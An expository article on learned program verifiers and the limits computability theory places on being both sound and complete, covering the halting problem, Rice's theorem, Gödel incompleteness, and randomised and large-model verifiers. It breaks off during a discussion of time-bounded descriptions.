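# Learned program verifiers and the limits on being both sound and complete

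## What does a program verifier do, and what do soundness and completeness mean?

A program verifier is a procedure that takes a computer program and a precise claim about its behaviour, and returns a verdict on whether the claim holds. Verifiers are used in formal verification, which aims to establish by mathematical proof, rather than trial runs, that software does what it should. A programmer who uses Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier) or Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) writes the claim next to the code, and the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. Researchers now also build verifiers from trained models, chiefly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do in principle, shows that no verifier can be right every time it answers and also answer for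 every program. How far this limit applies to a trained model depends on what "right" and "answers" mean, so the definitions come first.

### One loop and three answers

Take a program of four lines:

```
input n              (a whole number, 0 or more)
x := 3
repeat n times:
    x := x + 7
```

Suppose x must never equal 700, perhaps because another part of the system treats 700 as an error code. The specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do, is then "whatever n is, x never equals 700".

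The correct verdict is yes. At the start x is 3, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Adding 7 does not change the remainder, so x leaves remainder 3 after every round. Since 700 leaves remainder 0, x never equals 700. A verifier that finds this argument can cover infinitely many values of n without running the program. The condition that x leaves remainder 3 is a loop invariant, meaning that it is true before the loop and still true after each round.

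If x starts at 0 instead of 3, the correct verdict changes to no, because the program reaches 700 when n = 100. An input that proves the verdict is no is called a counterexample.

A cruder verifier might track only the range in which x lies. For the original program, it works out that x is at least 3 and has no upper bound, since n has none. It cannot rule out 700, which lies in that range, but it also has no value of n that leads to 700. It therefore abstains, meaning it returns "unknown", even though the program is correct.

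Most specifications have two parts, a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the result (the postcondition). *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that finds the largest element of a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that no element exceeds the result and some element equals it. The second half of the postcondition is easy to forget. Without it, a verifier would be right to accept a function that always returns the largest number the machine can store, because a verifier checks the program against the specification as written, not against what the programmer intended.

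### Sound, complete, and silent

A verifier is sound if every verdict it gives is correct. Abstaining is never an error, so returning "unknown" on a correct program does not make the crude range-tracking verifier unsound. A verifier is complete if it accepts every program that meets its specification. The crude verifier is incomplete because it did not accept that correct program.

Wilf and colleagues express soundness and completeness as relations between sets. For a given specification, let Y be the set of programs that satisfy it and Z the set that the verifier accepts. Soundness means Z ⊆ Y, so every accepted program is correct. Completeness means Y ⊆ Z, so every correct program is accepted. They then apply these definitions to the most common way of checking software, running it on a few inputs. Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test checks that the program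 returns "true" for 3. A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes but is wrong, so a test suite used as a verifier is unsound. Verus is sound, provided that its own code and the components it relies on have no faults, but it is incomplete because it rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds annotations, such as loop invariants, that help it complete the proof.

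The difference mattered in their own experiment, in which they trained a language model to write verified programs. They used a method that learns only from the programs Verus accepted. Because Verus is incomplete, a rejected program may still be correct, so penalising rejected attempts could have discouraged the model from writing correct programs. Selecting accepted programs helped a great deal. When they instead trained on everything the model wrote, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt fell by more than half on each of three benchmarks.

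Some verifiers instead fail to answer by running forever. Henglein, in Communications of the ACM, treats that as practically the same as answering "don't know", and a time limit makes the two identical. The International Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest between verification tools, allowed each tool 15 minutes of processor time in 2025. In its termination category, tools must decide whether a program eventually stops, whatever its input. According to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026), a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong "terminates" loses 32. Guessing "terminates" therefore gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 94 per cent of the time. A sound verifier doesn't need to weigh these odds, because it answers only when it has established the answer.

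A verifier settles a program when it returns a definite yes or no on it, as opposed to abstaining or running for ever.

### The verifier as a function

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, give a small mathematical model of all this. They fix a programming language and a collection of assertions about programs, which may be infinite as long as its members can be listed one by one. Each assertion a stands for the set of programs of which it is true, written γ(a). Their examples include "the program is at most n symbols long", "the program stops within n steps on every input", and statements that an output lies in a certain interval. The crude verifier above kept track of facts of this last kind.

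A verifier V is then a function that takes a program P and an assertion a and returns one of two values, t for "true" or ? for "don't know". Two conditions apply. The function must be total, so it returns a value on every pair after finitely many steps. It must also be computable, which means that some algorithm carries it out, an algorithm being a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow. Soundness and completeness become a pair of implications:

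- V is sound if V(P, a) = t implies P ∈ γ(a).
- V is complete if P ∈ γ(a) implies V(P, a) = t.

The model has no separate "no" answer, but it can represent a verifier that also refutes programs if the collection contains the opposite of each assertion. For example, a sound "no" to "x never equals 700" is then a sound t for "x equals 700 for some n".

Neither property is useful alone, because a trivial verifier can have it. A verifier that returns ? on every input is sound because it makes no false claim, and one that returns t on every input is complete because it misses no correct program. Bertrand Meyer, in an article for Communications of the ACM, compares the first to a bank that prevents fraud by rejecting every transaction. The goal is therefore a sound verifier that settles many programs, and Cousot and colleagues give a reason to think that any sound verifier that misses a true assertion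 can be improved. Suppose the verifier returns ? for some program Q and an assertion b that is true of Q. A new verifier can first compare its input with this pair, return t if they match, and otherwise do what the old verifier did. The new verifier always stops, is still sound, and proves one more thing, but whoever builds it must already know that b is true of Q.

Now suppose that a verifier in this model is both sound and complete. If it returns ? on a program, the program does not satisfy the assertion, because completeness would have required a t. So ? now means "no" instead of "don't know", and both of the verifier's possible answers are correct statements about the program. Since the verifier also stops on every input, it is a decider for whether programs satisfy their assertions.

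Some assertions have deciders. For "the program is at most n symbols long", the decider counts the symbols. For assertions about what programs do when they run, however, Cousot and colleagues prove that a sound and complete verifier exists only in trivial cases, where each assertion holds for every program or for none.

A question about programs is undecidable if no decider exists for it, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program in the class. The question may still be easy to answer for a particular program. Meyer gives the example of two loops that do nothing, one with the exit condition "True" and one with the exit condition "False". The first stops and the second never does, and a simple analyser can tell them apart, although the general question of whether a program stops is undecidable.

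Many undecidable questions are semi-decidable, which means that every true "yes" can be confirmed in finite time, but a "no" may never be. For example, we can find out whether a program stops on the input 0 by running it. If it stops, we know the answer after finitely many steps, but if it doesn't, the run never ends and never shows that the answer is no. In verification, violations are usually the side that can be confirmed, as the loop program shows. Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a value that brings x to 700 if one exists, so a search can always find a violation of a "never" specification. If no such value exists, the search never ends, and showing that the program is correct takes an argument like the one about remainders. When both the "yes" and the "no" of a question are semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because we can alternate steps of the two searches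 until one finishes, as one of them must.

### The same words with their meanings exchanged

Work on finding bugs often swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Meyer calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) reverses these meanings, calling a bug finder sound if it makes only valid reports and complete if it eventually reports any given bug. Usage also varies in research on data races, which are bugs where parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other's data. *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction* (Huang, Meredith and Rosu, 2014) calls techniques that raise false alarms "unsound", while other work calls a detector sound when it misses no race.

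None of these usages is mistaken, because they all fit a definition that Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens gives in his lecture slides, where an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. The usages differ in what the analysis claims. If the tool reports "this program has a race", soundness rules out false alarms, and if it reports "this program is free of type errors", soundness rules out missed errors. In an example from Meyer, an analyser wrongly concludes that a piece of code can never run. In a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, this is a false alarm, which Meyer calls a failure of completeness. In a compiler that deletes dead code to make programs faster, the same mistake removes something the program needs, which is a failure of soundness.

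Meyer's analyses have two outcomes, pass and reject. A rejection need not mean that the program is faulty, so an analysis that rejects everything counts as sound. When a verifier can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", a "no" means that the program is faulty, so a verifier that answered "no" for every program would be wrong about all the correct ones. From here on, "sound" means that every yes and every no is correct, and "complete" means that every program that meets its specification gets a yes. A verifier that cannot tell must return "unknown" to remain sound.

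### Where the learning goes

A learned verifier uses a trained model to reach its verdicts or to search for evidence. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) sorts the uses of language models in this field by what the model's output can affect. Whether a verifier can guarantee soundness depends on which category it falls into.

In the most direct setup, the model itself gives the verdict. Sultan and colleagues gave models C programs and asked whether each one stops on all inputs. In one program, a variable i starts somewhere between −5 and 5, and the loop runs forever once i reaches 0. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to describe the endless run, which a separate tool then checked, but an answer of "terminates" required no evidence. The soundness of such a verifier depends entirely on the model's reliability, and even a high measured accuracy does not guarantee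 soundness.

Mitchell and Wang defend direct judgement by a model for questions that no formal tool can handle. Their example is a request handler that depends on two outside libraries whose source code is unavailable. Whether the handler is safe depends on documentation, security advisories and unwritten conventions, which a model can read. To make the model's judgement easier to inspect, they split the question into small claims and record whether the evidence for and against each one is absent, weak or strong. In their worked trace, the model first finds weak support for the claim that one library is safe. A later finding elsewhere leads it to re-examine the library with a narrower question, and it records strong evidence against the claim. The recorded strengths can only rise, and there are finitely many levels, so the procedure cannot loop forever. An auditor can see where each conclusion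 came from, but the conclusions may still be wrong, and Mitchell and Wang have yet to implement or test the proposal.

In a second arrangement, the model proposes evidence and a conventional program checks it. Mitchell and Wang call this the dominant arrangement, as does *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026). The evidence is often a loop invariant. If a model proposes "x is odd" for the four-line program, the checker rejects it, because x starts at 3 but is 10 after one round. "x is at least 3" survives every round, but it does not exclude 700, so it does not help the proof. "x is not 700" is true, but the checker still rejects it, because it tests one round at a time and assumes only the proposed condition. If x were 693, the next round would produce 700. (In a real run x is never 693, but the proposal does not include that fact.) "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" holds at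 the start, survives every round and excludes 700, so the checker accepts it. *Quokka* (2025) uses nearly the same example, in which the model supplies the remainder condition and two queries to a verifier complete the proof.

If the checker is sound, a bad proposal can waste time and may lead to an "unknown" result, but it never makes the checker accept an incorrect program. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* warns that an invented invariant can still mislead a developer who reads it without running the check, even if the tool would reject it. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote specifications, programs, invariants and proofs for more than thirty algorithms, and Dafny checked them. The successes include a difficult test of whether a graph stays connected after any two of its points are removed. Dafny can confirm that such a program meets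 its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification describes the right problem. Evidence that a simple procedure can check is called a certificate. Certificates are the main way to work around an unreliable model, as discussed below.

Finally, a model can steer a conventional tool that is already sound. It might choose which part of the program the tool examines first, or which kind of fact the tool tracks. On the four-line program, the tool would return "yes" if the model picked remainders and "unknown" if it picked ranges. Both outcomes are sound because the model's choice, unlike a proposed invariant, makes no claim about the program that could be false. This arrangement can overlap with the second. *Quokka* has its model propose invariants, which the verifier must test, but scores them by how much they speed up the verifier.

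## Why can no verifier be sound and also settle every program?

A verifier is a program, so anyone who has its code can write a second program that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the second program's own text, and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The impossibility result relies on this construction. The argument is easiest to follow when the specification is termination, meaning that a given program eventually stops on a given input. The halting problem is the task of deciding this for every program and every input.

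### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

Suppose that V decides termination. Given the text of a program p and an input x, V always returns either "stops" or "runs forever" after finitely many steps, and the answer is always correct.

A program's text is a string of symbols, so a program can take its own text as input. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source code. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual modern proof, which uses V as a component of the following program q.

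```
program q, with input p      (p is the text of a program)
    run V on the pair (p, p)
    if V returns "stops":         loop forever
    if V returns "runs forever":  stop
```

Apart from V, q takes only a few lines to write, and V exists by assumption, so q is an ordinary program. When q runs on its own text, p is q, so V has to return a verdict on whether q stops when run on q, which is the run in progress.

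- Suppose V returns "stops". Then q enters its endless loop, so q runs forever on q and the verdict is wrong.
- Suppose V returns "runs forever". Then q stops at once, and the verdict is wrong again.

V must return one of the two answers, so it is wrong about this pair. This contradicts the assumption that V is never wrong, so no such V exists and the halting problem is undecidable.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The name comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text used as an input, where each cell records whether that program stops on that input. The program q differs from the program in row p at column p, which is on the table's diagonal. If V existed, q would have its own row and would have to differ from itself where that row meets the diagonal.

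Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but according to Hamkins and Nenu, that paper contains neither the halting problem nor the proof above. Turing designed his machines, idealised computers that work on an endless tape, to run forever while printing the digits of a number. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, and that none can decide whether it ever prints a particular symbol. The self-referential proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, partly because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other. The printing problem is the more familiar of the two in verification, because "this program never prints that symbol" has the same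 form as "x never equals 700".

How much "undecidable" rules out depends on what counts as a method. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, compared undecidability results with older proofs that a problem cannot be solved with certain given instruments, such as the proof that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle. In undecidability results the instruments are algorithms, which Post thought seem to be the only instruments people have.

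### From stopping to every other question about behaviour

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond termination to more practical specifications. The proof uses reduction, which turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the second would also solve the first.

Take the specification "always returns the square of its input", and suppose that S decides whether a program meets it. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, write this program:

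```
program t, with input n
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return n × n
```

If p stops on x, then t reaches its last line whatever n is, so it always returns the square and S returns "yes". If p runs forever on x, then t never returns anything for any n, so S returns "no". Either way, S's verdict on t correctly answers whether p stops on x. We can write t without running it, by pasting p and x into a template. A decider for squaring would therefore give us a decider for halting, which cannot exist.

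The same argument works for any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided some programs have it and others don't. Let the idle program be one that loops forever on every input. We can assume it lacks the property, because otherwise we can work with the opposite property, and a decider for one is a decider for the other. Some program b has the property, so we replace the last line of t with "run b on n and return its result". If p stops on x, t behaves like b and has the property. If p runs forever on x, t behaves like the idle program and lacks it. So a decider for the property would decide halting.

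By Rice's theorem, a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on input-output behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover being at most n symbols long, because two programs can behave alike and differ in length. It also doesn't cover stopping on input 0 within n steps, because one program can be slower than another that gives the same outputs. Running the program for n steps decides whether it has this second property. Andrea Asperti has extended the theorem to some properties that also take running time or memory into account.

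Rice stated the result for sets of numbers that programs generate, and also blocked an obvious escape. Since the proof relies on programs that run forever, a verifier might do better if it only had to handle programs that always stop. Consider, though, the following program, again built from p and x:

```
program u, with input n
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has stopped by then, return 1; otherwise return 0
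```

This program stops on every input. It returns 1 for some n exactly when p stops on x, so a verifier that could settle "u never returns 1" for every such u would again decide halting. Rice proved the general statement for programs that always stop, and extended it to the smaller class of programs that fix the number of rounds of each loop before the loop starts. The four-line program that adds 7 to x is in that smaller class. Its specification is easy to prove, but no algorithm settles every specification of that form for every program in the class.

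The version for verifiers follows quickly. The theorem of Cousot and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies to collections of assertions about input-output behaviour and to sound verifiers that meet two modest conditions. For each program, the verifier must prove at least one assertion, even if that assertion is true of all programs. If it proves an assertion, it must also prove every weaker assertion in the collection. Such a verifier is complete if and only if the collection is trivial, meaning that each assertion in it holds for every program or for none.

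A verifier in this model that is both sound and complete decides whether each of its assertions holds for a given program. By Rice's theorem, each assertion must then hold for every program or for none. This half of the proof doesn't use the two conditions, so dropping them would not make a sound and complete verifier possible for assertions that hold for some programs but not others. The converse needs them to exclude verifiers that are incomplete only because they return ? when they could give an answer. For example, if the only assertion in the collection is true of every program, a verifier that always returns ? is sound but not complete.

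### Every sound verifier comes with a program it misses

A proof by contradiction shows that a perfect verifier does not exist, but it leaves open how a real, imperfect verifier falls short. The same program q supplies the answer. Let V now be any sound termination verifier, which may abstain or run forever on some inputs, and add a line to q:

```
program q, with input p
    run V on the pair (p, p)
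    if V returns "stops":         loop forever
    if V returns "runs forever":  stop
    if V returns "unknown":       loop forever
```

As before, q runs on its own text. If V returned "stops", q would loop, and if V returned "runs forever", q would stop. Either verdict would be false, so V, being sound, returns neither. If V abstains, q enters the loop in its last line, and if V runs forever, q waits forever. So q does run forever on its own text, and V has failed to settle this even though we now know the answer.

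A short program can take the text of any verifier V, insert it into the template and print q. The argument relies only on V having a text, so it applies whether a programmer wrote every line or most of the text is trained weights. Randomised verifiers need a separate argument, given below.

We can now patch the verifier. Let W return "runs forever" on the pair (q, q) and do whatever V does on every other pair. This patch requires knowing that the new verdict is true, which the argument proves. W is sound and settles strictly more than V. But inserting W's text into the template gives a program r that W cannot settle. Since W settles q, r must be different from q.

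Automating the patches does not help either. We could build a verifier that generates q, r and all their successors while it runs V, and returns "runs forever" whenever its input matches one of them. That verifier would cover infinitely many of these programs, but it is itself a finite program, so the same construction gives another program that it cannot settle. Cousot and colleagues reach the corresponding conclusion in their model: for any nontrivial collection of assertions about behaviour, there is no best verifier.

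Computability theorists call a set A productive if some computable function takes the code of any algorithm that lists only members of A and returns a member that the algorithm never lists. The set of programs that run forever on their own text is productive. The function turns any algorithm that lists only such programs into a program L that waits for its input to appear in the list and then stops. If L stopped on its own text, L would be in the list, but everything in the list runs forever on its own text. So L runs forever on its own text and is missing from the list. The program q is built from V in the same way, and it stops on exactly those p for which V returns "runs forever" on (p, p).

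We know that q runs forever only because we know that V is sound. If V is unsound, q may well stop, and the patch would then add a false verdict to W. Someone who cannot tell whether a complicated verifier is sound therefore cannot use this argument, and is no better able to settle q than the verifier is.

### What running a program can confirm

In each of these examples the verifier misses a program that runs forever. Programs that stop are no obstacle, because halting on a given input is semi-decidable, meaning that running the program until it stops confirms that it halts. Post proved that a set is decidable exactly when one algorithm can list its members and another can list its non-members. Given both lists, the alternating search described earlier decides the set. If a sound method could confirm every case where a program runs forever, combining it with running the program would decide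 the halting problem. That problem is undecidable, so no such method exists.

The question whether a program stops on every input is worse, since no general method can confirm all of its true "yes" answers and none can confirm all of its true "no" answers. This is the question that tools face in the termination category of the software verification competition. A run that has not yet stopped is no proof that it never will, and there are infinitely many inputs to try. Two small programs, again built from any p and x, turn this intuition into a proof:

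```
program a, with input n
    run p on x

program b, with input n
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has stopped by then, loop forever; otherwise stop
```

Program a stops on every input exactly when p stops on x, so a method that confirmed every true "no" could be applied to a to confirm that p runs forever on x whenever it does. Program b stops on every input exactly when p runs forever on x, so a method that confirmed every true "yes" could be applied to b to confirm the same thing. Neither method exists, because no method can confirm every true "runs forever".

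Turing's question of whether a machine prints infinitely many digits also belongs to this harder group. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate it with a program that searches for twin primes and prints a digit each time it finds a new pair. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and no one knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. Running the program for longer will never settle the question, because another pair may turn up after any gap, however long.

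The table sorts some typical questions by what a general method could confirm in finite time.

| Question about a program | Every true "yes"? | Every true "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on input 0 within 1,000 steps? | yes | yes |
| Does it stop on input 0? | yes | no |
| Does it avoid returning 700 on every input? | no | yes |
| Does it stop on every input? | no | no |
| Does it always return the square of its input? | no | no |

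The last row depends on whether the specification requires the program to halt. A program can fail to return the square either by returning a wrong number or by running forever. We can observe a wrong number after finitely many steps, but we can't observe that a run is endless. If the specification only requires that any number the program returns is the right one, every violation is observable, and the question belongs in the same row as the one about 700. Verification researchers call this weaker requirement partial correctness. A program that never returns anything satisfies it, so researchers usually prove termination separately.

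The first two rows also show that checking an assertion can be easy even when finding the strongest true one is impossible. Cousot and colleagues take the assertions "stops on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, together with one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier for this collection only has to run the program on input 0 for n steps, and it is both sound and complete. This doesn't conflict with their theorem, because running time is not input-output behaviour. An analyser, by contrast, receives only the program and has to return the strongest assertion in the collection that is true of it. For a program that stops on input 0 after exactly 12 steps, it would return the assertion with n = 12, and for one that never stops on input 0, it would return the assertion that is true of every program. Such an analyser would decide halting, so it cannot exist. When the collection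 is finite, an analyser can try the verifier on each assertion and keep the strongest one proved. With infinitely many assertions, that search may never end. Cousot and colleagues take this as a precise form of the common belief that analysing programs is harder than verifying them.

### Gödel's theorem as a fact about verifiers

A verifier might look for proofs instead of running programs. In a formal theory, a proof is a finite text that starts from fixed axioms and applies fixed rules, and a simple program can check whether a given text is a proof. Let T be a formal theory that can express statements like "program p runs forever on input x". An algorithm can list every theorem of T by checking all texts in order of length. Post pointed out that an algorithm can generate the assertions of any symbolic logic.

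This gives a termination verifier. Given the pair (p, x), it searches the texts until it finds a proof in T that p stops on x or a proof that p runs forever on x, then returns the corresponding verdict. If T proves only truths, the verifier is sound, so the construction above produces a program g that runs forever on its own text, although T cannot prove this. Run on its own text, g searches for a proof in T that it never stops, and stops if it finds one. T cannot prove that g stops on its own text either, because that is false. So T can neither prove nor refute the true statement "g runs forever on g".

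This is a form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which says that a sound theory whose proofs an algorithm can check cannot prove some true statements. Gödel's own version does not mention programs and assumes only a form of consistency, which is weaker than soundness. Post describes the theorem as one about the "incompleteness and extendibility" of logics, and extendibility corresponds to the patching of verifiers. Adding "g runs forever on g" to T as a new axiom gives a stronger theory that is still sound but fails to settle some other program.

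Our argument that g runs forever assumes that T proves only truths. If T is strong enough to formalize that argument, it cannot prove its own soundness, even just for its theorems about programs running forever. Otherwise it would also prove that g runs forever, and we have seen that it does not. So a person who accepts that g runs forever is relying on an assumption about T that T cannot prove.

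Some correct programs therefore have no proof of correctness in a given theory. A tool that accepts a program only when it has a proof in a fixed logic will never accept g, however long it searches and however good its guidance is, because no such proof exists. A stronger logic may contain a proof for g, but other correct programs will have no proof in that logic.

### What the theorem leaves open

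Every sound verifier leaves some program unsettled, but which program depends on the verifier. For any program p and input x, some sound verifier settles whether p stops on x. Consider two verifiers that abstain on every pair except (p, x), where one returns "stops" and the other returns "runs forever". One of these verdicts is true, so one of the verifiers is sound, though we may not know which. Undecidability concerns a single method that has to work for all programs, and a question about one program with one input is always decidable.

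The theorem doesn't show that any ordinary program is hard to verify. The program q contains the full text of the verifier it defeats and runs that verifier on a copy of itself, which there is no reason for a payroll system or a device driver to do. A program can also be hard for other reasons. The twin-prime program is short, but nobody can currently establish whether it prints infinitely many digits, because number theorists lack a proof. If one of them finds a proof, a verifier can check it and settle the program.

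The theorem also does not forbid proving any particular program correct. Rice remarked in the original paper that special methods will exist for particular functions, and the remainder argument for the four-line program is one such method. But nothing guarantees that a person or a fixed procedure will always find the right method. How often one can be found in practice depends on which programs people write. For one standard type of Turing machine, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that an algorithm can settle a share of all programs that approaches 100 per cent as the programs grow, although the programs it settles may not be the ones people want to verify.

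## Does it matter that the verifier is learned, randomised or very large?

A verifier fails on the program q because q contains a copy of it, so the proof covers every verifier with a finite text. A verifier might avoid this failure if it had no finite text, made random choices, or were large enough to store every answer anyone will need.

### A trained model is a program

A trained model consists of weights, a long list of numbers set by training, and inference code, which uses them to turn an input into an output. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so the weights and code together form a finite text. Pasting that text into the template produces a program q on which the model gives a wrong verdict, abstains or never finishes. If the model calls other tools or rereads its answer ten times before replying, the text includes the code for this as well.

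Research on neural networks as abstract computers supports this. It mostly concerns recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, so that a network of fixed size can read an input of any length. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) summarises what such networks can do with different kinds of weights. Networks with integer weights can do no more than a machine with a fixed, finite memory, while those with rational weights (fractions of whole numbers) can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Every weight stored in the usual way on a digital computer is rational.

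Size matters in practice because a very large language model cannot read the q built from it. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, so q is longer than that, and language models accept only much shorter inputs. The model's failure on q is therefore no reason to doubt its verdicts on programs of ordinary length. The proof leaves open whether a model could be right about every program much shorter than itself.

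### Random choices

Language models usually pick each next word at random, using probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different verdicts on different runs. Levin points out in *Forbidden Information* that no algorithm can keep producing longer and longer strings that have no description half as long as themselves, but a string of coin tosses almost always has this property. Coin tosses succeed at this task because nearly any string will do, whereas a question about termination has only one right answer.

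If a randomised verifier V gives the right verdict with a probability above one half on every program and input, a deterministic procedure can find that verdict. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the procedure runs V for k steps on each of the 2^k possible sequences of k coin tosses, and records the share of sequences that have led to each verdict, "stops" or "runs forever". It returns the first verdict whose share exceeds one half. For example, suppose V returns "stops" as soon as it tosses heads, and "runs forever" if its first two tosses are both tails. The share for "stops" is 1/2 after one toss and 3/4 after two, so the procedure returns "stops".

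As k grows, the shares approach V's true probabilities, so the right verdict's share eventually passes one half and the wrong verdict's never does. The procedure always stops with the right verdict, which would make it a decider for halting, so no such V exists. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved a stronger result in 1956, which Levin restates. If a randomised algorithm has any positive chance of producing a particular infinite table of answers, then an ordinary algorithm can compute that table. This is because, if the overall chance of success is positive, some finite opening sequence of tosses raises it above one half. A programmer could write that sequence into the code and use the procedure above for the rest.

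We can also put the procedure inside q, so that q works out which verdict V gives more than half the time on the pair (p, p) and does the opposite. If V were right more than half the time about q run on its own text, q would find that verdict and do the opposite, making the verdict wrong. So V is right about q run on its own text at most half the time. Taking the majority vote of a thousand runs of V doesn't avoid this limit, because the vote is itself a randomised verifier, and there is another program on which it is right at most half the time.

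Randomness can make a sound verifier faster, but it cannot increase the set of programs the verifier is able to settle. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) points out that if a randomised algorithm never gives a wrong answer, whatever the coin tosses, a deterministic search over all possible tosses can replace it. The search returns the first verdict it finds, so it settles every program that the randomised verifier has any chance of settling.

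### The table of right answers and the number that replaces it

The effect of a verifier's size is easiest to study with programs that take no input, since a programmer can write any input into the program's text. We also assume a programming language into which programs from any other language can be translated with a fixed number of extra bits.

There are 2^(n+1) − 1 programs of at most n bits, so for any given n there is a finite table that records whether each one stops. A verifier that contains this table can look up every answer. Undecidability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single verifier for programs of all lengths. However, it is possible that nobody knows what the table contains.

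The number H of halting programs of at most n bits is enough to work out which of them halt, and it is much shorter than the full table. For n = 2, there are seven programs: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we know that exactly three of them halt, we can run all seven, one step of each in turn, until three have stopped. The other four must run forever. Since H is less than 2^(n+1), it takes only n + 1 binary digits to write down. For programs of up to a million bits, the table has about 2^1,000,001 entries, while H takes about 125 kilobytes. Janis Barzdin noted in 1968 that naming the slowest halting program works equally well, because any program that runs for longer than that one will run forever.

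No correct verifier can be much shorter than H. Suppose that V has a text of v bits and settles every program of at most n bits correctly, and consider this program:

```
program r
    use V to find all programs of at most n bits that stop
    run each of these to its end and collect the outputs
    print the first string that is not among the outputs
```

Since r runs only programs that stop, r also stops. If r were at most n bits long, its output would be among the outputs it collected, but r prints a string that isn't among them. So r has more than n bits. It consists of V, the number n and some fixed code, so v is at least n minus the few bits needed for n and the fixed code. Bienvenu and colleagues prove a sharp version of this for H itself, showing that even given n, every description of H has at least n bits minus a constant.

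This also limits randomised verifiers that occasionally make errors. Bienvenu and colleagues show that when such a verifier is given a random program of at most n bits, the probability of a wrong verdict or no verdict, over both the choice of program and the coin tosses, stays above some positive constant for all large n, where the constant depends on the verifier. To prove this, they suppose the probability of failure is below 2^−d and simulate the verifier on all programs and all sequences of tosses until the average chance of no answer falls below 2^−d. Adding up the chances of "stops" over all the programs then estimates H to within about 2^(n−d). Since the correction can be written in n − d bits, H would have a description of roughly n − d bits, which is impossible when d is large.

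Coin tosses do make one weaker goal possible. A randomised algorithm can, with positive probability, produce a complete table of guesses whose error rate comes as close to zero as we like at infinitely many lengths. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can do this. But the lengths with low error differ between runs, so at any particular length the error rate averaged over runs still does not vanish.

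Guessing H by tossing n + 1 coins succeeds with probability 2^−(n+1). Levin proves that even with the best randomised method, the chance of getting all the programs right falls roughly as 2^−n.

The bound on v applies to a verifier that settles every program up to some length. For a verifier that may abstain, the corresponding measure is the instance complexity of a program x, which is the length of the shortest verifier that always stops, never gives a wrong verdict, and settles x. It is never much more than the length of the shortest description of x, because a verifier can store x with its answer and abstain on everything else, like the patch for q. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, reports a theorem of Buhrman and Orponen which implies that for infinitely many programs, the shortest such verifier is at most a constant shorter than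 one that stores the answer. Kummer also constructs an undecidable problem in which all the instance complexities are far smaller than the programs' shortest descriptions.

### A trillion weights and a time limit

The weights of the trillion-parameter model contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so the bound on v would allow it to settle every program of up to nearly two terabytes. A million-line program, at 40 characters a line, takes up 40 megabytes, which is 50,000 times less. The length bound alone therefore does not rule out a large model that is right about every program people actually write.

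The obstacle is time, because a verifier that uses H has to wait until the slowest halting program of at most n bits has stopped. No algorithm can compute, for each n, a number of steps by which every such program has stopped. If one could, we could decide the halting problem by running any program for that many steps and concluding that it runs forever if it is still going. So the waiting time eventually exceeds every computable function of n. Computer scientists call such functions busy beaver functions.

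A deployed model cannot run that long. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it reads or writes, and its operators limit the number of words, so the maximum time for an answer can be calculated in advance. Barzdin's lemma, also from 1968, shows the disadvantage of such a limit. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the lemma for a set A of whole numbers whose members an algorithm can list, and for the table recording which of the first N numbers belong to A.

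- For every such set A, a description of at most log N bits plus a constant produces the table, given N and unlimited time. (The logarithm is to base 2.)
- There is such a set A for which, under any computable time limit, every description that produces the table has at least c × N bits. Here c is a positive constant that depends on the time limit.

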